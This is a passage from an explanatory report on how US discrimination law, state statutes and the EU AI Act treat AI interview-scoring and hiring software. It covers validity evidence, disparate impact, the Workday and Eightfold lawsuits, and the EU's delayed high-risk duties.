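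They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which is harder to justify on its own. It would put pressure on employers whose tools reject one group much more often for no good reason. But a tool that scores applicants accurately can fall below a minimum that random scoring would pass. A minimum makes more sense if employers whose tools fall below it can defend them with evidence that the scores predict job performance.

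## What proof do discrimination law and the EU's high-risk rules demand?

New York City's law requires no evidence that a score predicts anything. US federal law may require an employer to produce such evidence, but usually only after somebody has shown that the score disadvantages one group more than another. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI will require vendors to document their testing before they sell a product, whether or not anyone has found such a disparity. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether they require any evidence about job performance.

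### Who has to prove what in a US court?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also prohibits requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another for no good business reason. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements kept out Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. Lawyers usually call it "disparate impact", another term for adverse impact.

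The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. Suppose the call-centre employer advances 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 380 of 1,000 Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant must first show that a particular practice, here the interview score with its cut-off of 50, caused the gap. The impact ratio is 0.76 and z is 5.4, so chance does not explain the gap. The employer must then show that the score is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

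Validity evidence matters only at the second step. If groups of applicants pass at equal rates, the case never reaches that step, so a candidate can't win this kind of case merely by proving that her "teamwork" score is noise. The first step is also hard for a candidate who knows only that she was rejected, because she needs the other applicants' results and race, which the employer and vendor hold.

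The third step could matter more for software than it did for paper tests, because a developer can produce many versions of a model. In HireVue's data on teachers, a mild penalty for group differences removed a third of the Black–White gap in scores and lowered the correlation with performance ratings by only 0.013. A claimant could argue that the model with the penalty is equally effective for practical purposes. The employer could reply that it is slightly worse, and a court would have to decide how much the difference matters.

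Disability claimants don't need to compare groups' pass rates, because the Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests that screen out an individual because of a disability. The act also requires employers to give tests in a way that measures the intended skill rather than an applicant's impaired hearing or speech. For a deaf candidate like the one in the Intuit complaint, this requirement is close to a legal demand for construct validity.

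### What do the Uniform Guidelines accept as validation?

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are the most detailed official account of what an employer should show at the second step. They treat a selection method with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, but do not require a study where there is no adverse impact.

Under the Guidelines, employers may use any of the three kinds of validity evidence, but two come with conditions that matter for interview scores. Employers can't rely on content validity for a test of traits such as personality, judgment or leadership. A construct study needs support from criterion-related research linking the measured quality to behaviour at work. Agreement with trained raters would therefore not be enough by itself. A test's name, popularity, marketing and user testimonials don't count as evidence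 of validity.

The Guidelines normally require a criterion-related study to reach statistical significance at the 5% level, but they set no minimum correlation. Amazon's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with overall performance among 290 people, which would just meet the significance requirement but explains about 1.4% of the variation in managers' ratings. The Guidelines call for closer scrutiny when a large study finds a low correlation and the test has a large adverse impact.

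An employer can rely on a vendor's study if the jobs involve substantially the same work, so HireVue's results could help a call centre but probably not a hospital. Many employers couldn't comply otherwise, because detecting a correlation of 0.24 with 80% probability requires performance records for about 135 people.

Validity studies require a lot of paperwork. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and objects that ordinary employers can't understand them. But buyers need some of these items. One requires the employer to report any statistical corrections for unreliable measures or range restriction, which together could more than double the correlation between HireVue's scores and job performance.

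### The federal retreat

The federal government has largely stopped bringing adverse-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the adverse-impact theory.

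The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further on 9 June 2026, arguing that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out a promotion exam after White firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

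The Office would keep the three steps but make each easier for employers:

| Step | The statute | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact | The claimant shows that a particular practice caused it | The claimant must also rule out outside causes, from the first filing onwards |
| Job-relatedness | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary | Courts presume this unless the practice is irrational or arbitrary |
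| Alternative | The claimant shows an equally effective one | The employer wins if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

On this reading, an employer would rarely need a validation study. A "teamwork" score would count as plausibly related to call-centre work because of its name, even if its formula only counts words. The claimant in the teacher example would probably lose, since anyone could debate a difference of 0.013 in a correlation.

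The worry about pressure is serious, because an employer afraid of a lawsuit may adjust its hiring to produce the right ratio, which can itself be discrimination. But an employer may already keep a test despite a gap if it validates the test by showing that it works. A lower standard of proof relieves the pressure but also protects tests that don't work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view from the Office. She thinks civil-rights law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires, and she calls that law one of the few tools available until Congress passes new laws.

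The opinion doesn't bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still lose an adverse-impact case under Title VII, though the law firm expects defendants to use the Office's arguments. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September calling the doctrine valid and enforceable. The Office excluded age discrimination from its opinion, reasoning that adverse-impact claims about age don't raise the same problems because age lacks the special constitutional status of characteristics such as race.

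The federal government is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. Its personnel office removed them from its own hiring rules on 31 July 2026, but the EEOC's version still applied to private employers then, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The White House was reviewing the proposal in October. Seyfarth, another law firm, describes a related plan to end the Guidelines' record-keeping duties, which cover validation documents.

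Repealing the Guidelines would leave Title VII unchanged. Courts could still ask whether a score is job-related, but without a current official checklist, they might turn to earlier rulings and to professional standards such as SIOP's *Principles*.

Less data may also be available, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographics of their workforces. Bloomberg Government reports that the Office's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for adverse impact. Employers that stop testing will not know about a gap between groups until a claimant finds it.

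### What could the Workday and Eightfold cases reveal?

Two lawsuits could bring out evidence that regulators no longer seek. Both could set rules for the vendors that produce interview scores, although neither case concerns those scores.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large maker of human-resources software, in February 2023. He alleges that its system for recommending applicants discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer he applied to, so the case tests whether a vendor can be liable for screening applicants on employers' behalf.

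In May 2025, a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim proceed for applicants aged 40 or over across the country. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this stage as a low bar. Mobley met it by sufficiently alleging one common policy of scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants, and the court did not decide whether the software discriminates.

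Workday has since argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring adverse-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive notes, but Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims. On 22 June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). By 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

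If the case continues, Workday may have to hand over records of whom its software recommended and any studies of whether the recommendations were right. If the experts pool records from different jobs, the results could hide gaps between older and younger applicants, as pooling hid racial gaps at pymetrics.

The case may reveal less about validity. Under federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Courts also often keep companies' documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before trial, as one did in the lawsuit over CVS's video interviews.

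On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software matches applicants to jobs. Their claims, which don't depend on bias, fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that also governs background reports on job applicants, and a similar California law. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiles files on applicants and rates their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, as Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* explains. The system can also label people a "team player" or an "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

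If these files are "consumer reports", an employer must tell applicants about them, get permission, and give a rejected applicant a copy and a chance to correct mistakes. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a claim on behalf of many applicants could be very expensive. In a denial quoted by National Law Review, Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide.

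Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had supported the applicants' reading of the act in 2024, when it stated that the act covers algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, as Built In reports.

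A win for the applicants would let people see what a vendor had told an employer about them, but not necessarily whether the score was valid. A candidate can correct a wrong employment date, but it is much harder to dispute a 2.3 for likelihood of success without knowing how people with a 2.3 perform. An interview vendor would have a stronger defence than Eightfold, because its scores come from answers the candidate knowingly recorded for that employer.

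### Illinois, California and Colorado

States can keep enforcing adverse-impact rules of their own, and three have written rules that reach hiring software.

**Illinois** has the simplest rules. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is discriminatory, even if unintentionally. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for hiring decisions, and may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The amendment does not require a bias audit or a validation study. The state's older law on video interviews still applies.

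**California's** civil-rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, are more specific about evidence. They expressly cover software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether and how well the employer tested its software for bias, and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, which gives a claimant a better chance of finding out what happened.

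Businesses must comply with California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. People can generally opt out of such decisions, but an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. That exception gives employers a reason to collect validity evidence even where nobody has found a gap between groups.

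**Colorado's** 2024 law is the most ambitious of the three. It required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, and required employers to assess a system's effects, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions. The duties may have changed since 2024, so employers should check the current statute.

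### Why does the EU treat scoring candidates as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software by its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 4 includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Lawmakers reasoned that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. The act also applies to American vendors that sell their products in the EU.

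A vendor can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that only transcribes interviews might qualify. A vendor could also argue that a scoring system qualifies because a recruiter makes the final decision.

That argument should fail, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A "teamwork" score does this, and a written summary that calls a candidate dependable might too, even if it contains no number.

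The vendor makes the first judgment about whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, simplifies that registration, but national authorities can still ask for the reasoning.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 of the act already applies. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace. The 2026 changes leave the ban in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms.

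The ban covers only the inference of emotions, and the Commission reads it as limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software could therefore still look for enthusiasm in a transcript, but a product that concluded from a raised brow that a candidate was anxious would be illegal. Personality traits are not emotions, so a product that went straight from the video to a score for conscientiousness, as Retorio's did, might escape the ban, although it would still be high-risk. A vendor that infers anxiety in order to score neuroticism should not expect to escape the ban by calling the result a personality trait.

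### What must a vendor document?

These are the main duties for vendors of high-risk systems, with what each could mean for the candidate who scored 41:

| Duty | General requirement | Applied to a "teamwork" score |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, representative data, state what they are supposed to measure, and look for bias | Explain why raters' marks for short recordings represent teamwork |
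| Documentation (Article 11) | Record how the system works and how the vendor tested it | Report accuracy overall and for particular groups |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers how accurate the system is and where it may fail | Warn about poor audio or unfamiliar accents |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand, question and override the output | Let a recruiter advance the candidate despite her score |
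| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and maintain it | Test again after replacing the language model |

The act's data duty comes closest to requiring evidence of construct validity. Vendors must record their assumptions about what the data measure, and a regulator who reads that a "teamwork" target consists of strangers' impressions can ask for more evidence. The accuracy duty applies throughout a product's life, so it still covers a model that the vendor changes after its validation study.

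Testing for bias requires information that many European companies avoid collecting, such as candidates' ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets vendors, and now employers, process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias when they can't do so any other way. They must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not share them with other parties. The ban on sharing protects candidates, but it could make it harder for an outside researcher to repeat the test.

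The act also requires employers to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and tell candidates about its use. It doesn't require a person to review every rejection. Oversight may achieve little if reviewers see the score first, since Lakhiwal and colleagues found that evaluators who saw the software's scores discounted their own judgment.

### Who checks?

The vendor of interview software reviews its own quality controls and documentation, then declares that the system complies. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only use listed in Annex III that can currently require an assessment by an outside body.

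National authorities can investigate later, demand the documentation and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No one knows how often authorities will use these powers for hiring software. New York City's experience suggests that an authority that waits for complaints will receive few, because candidates can't see how the software scored them.

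The act does improve on New York's law in one respect. Vendors must register high-risk systems in a public database and include the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. Researchers could then compare vendors' figures without asking each company for a white paper, but they couldn't check how a vendor arrived at its number because they would not see the full technical documentation.

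### Does "accuracy" mean predicting job performance?

The AI Act doesn't define accuracy or say which measure an interview vendor should use. One vendor could report a 0.66 correlation with trained raters' scores as its accuracy, while another could report a 0.24 correlation with job performance. The first product would look much better in the database, even though predicting job performance is harder and more useful than matching raters' scores.

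The accuracy requirement is better read as depending on what the vendor says the system is for. The vendor must document accuracy in relation to the system's "intended purpose", which the act defines partly by the vendor's sales material, and explain why the chosen measure is appropriate. Agreement with raters is a fair measure if the vendor promises only to reproduce the rating that a trained assessor would give, but it doesn't test an advertised claim that the scores identify people who will do the job well.

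Under this reading, a vendor can describe its product as decision support that applies a rubric consistently and never study job performance, even though employers would still use the scores to decide whom to hire. Technical standards or official guidance could require vendors to report criterion-related evidence or state that they have none. Even then, the act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum, and there is no agreement on whether 0.24 is appropriate for rejecting people.

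### Why did the EU delay the duties?

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring. Some articles published in August still gave the old date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the act.

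The EU's lawmakers justify the delay by saying that the technical standards vendors were supposed to follow were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. They argue that starting on time would have raised costs without a workable way to show compliance. This is a reasonable argument for interview scores, because nobody has settled what accuracy means for them.

Critics reply that candidates suffer because the authorities are late. The EU's data-protection bodies, which lawmakers consulted in January 2026, worried about postponing central safeguards while AI was changing so quickly. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights attacked the wider package of changes as a rollback of people's rights.

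In the meantime, EU discrimination law still protects candidates, and data-protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50 may already need to offer human review.

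The duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. This less noticed exemption could matter more than the 16-month delay. According to the amending regulation, one lawful sale before the deadline is enough to cover further sales of the same type and model. A vendor that launches an interview scorer in November 2027 could keep selling it to new customers without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption rewards vendors for keeping old models, and it will provoke disputes over whether replacing a language model or rewriting a prompt counts as a significant change.

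The extra time is long enough for a vendor to score applicants, wait a year and compare the scores with job performance. Vendors that do this will have better evidence in December 2027 than they could have offered in August 2026, but the regulation doesn't require them to start such a study.
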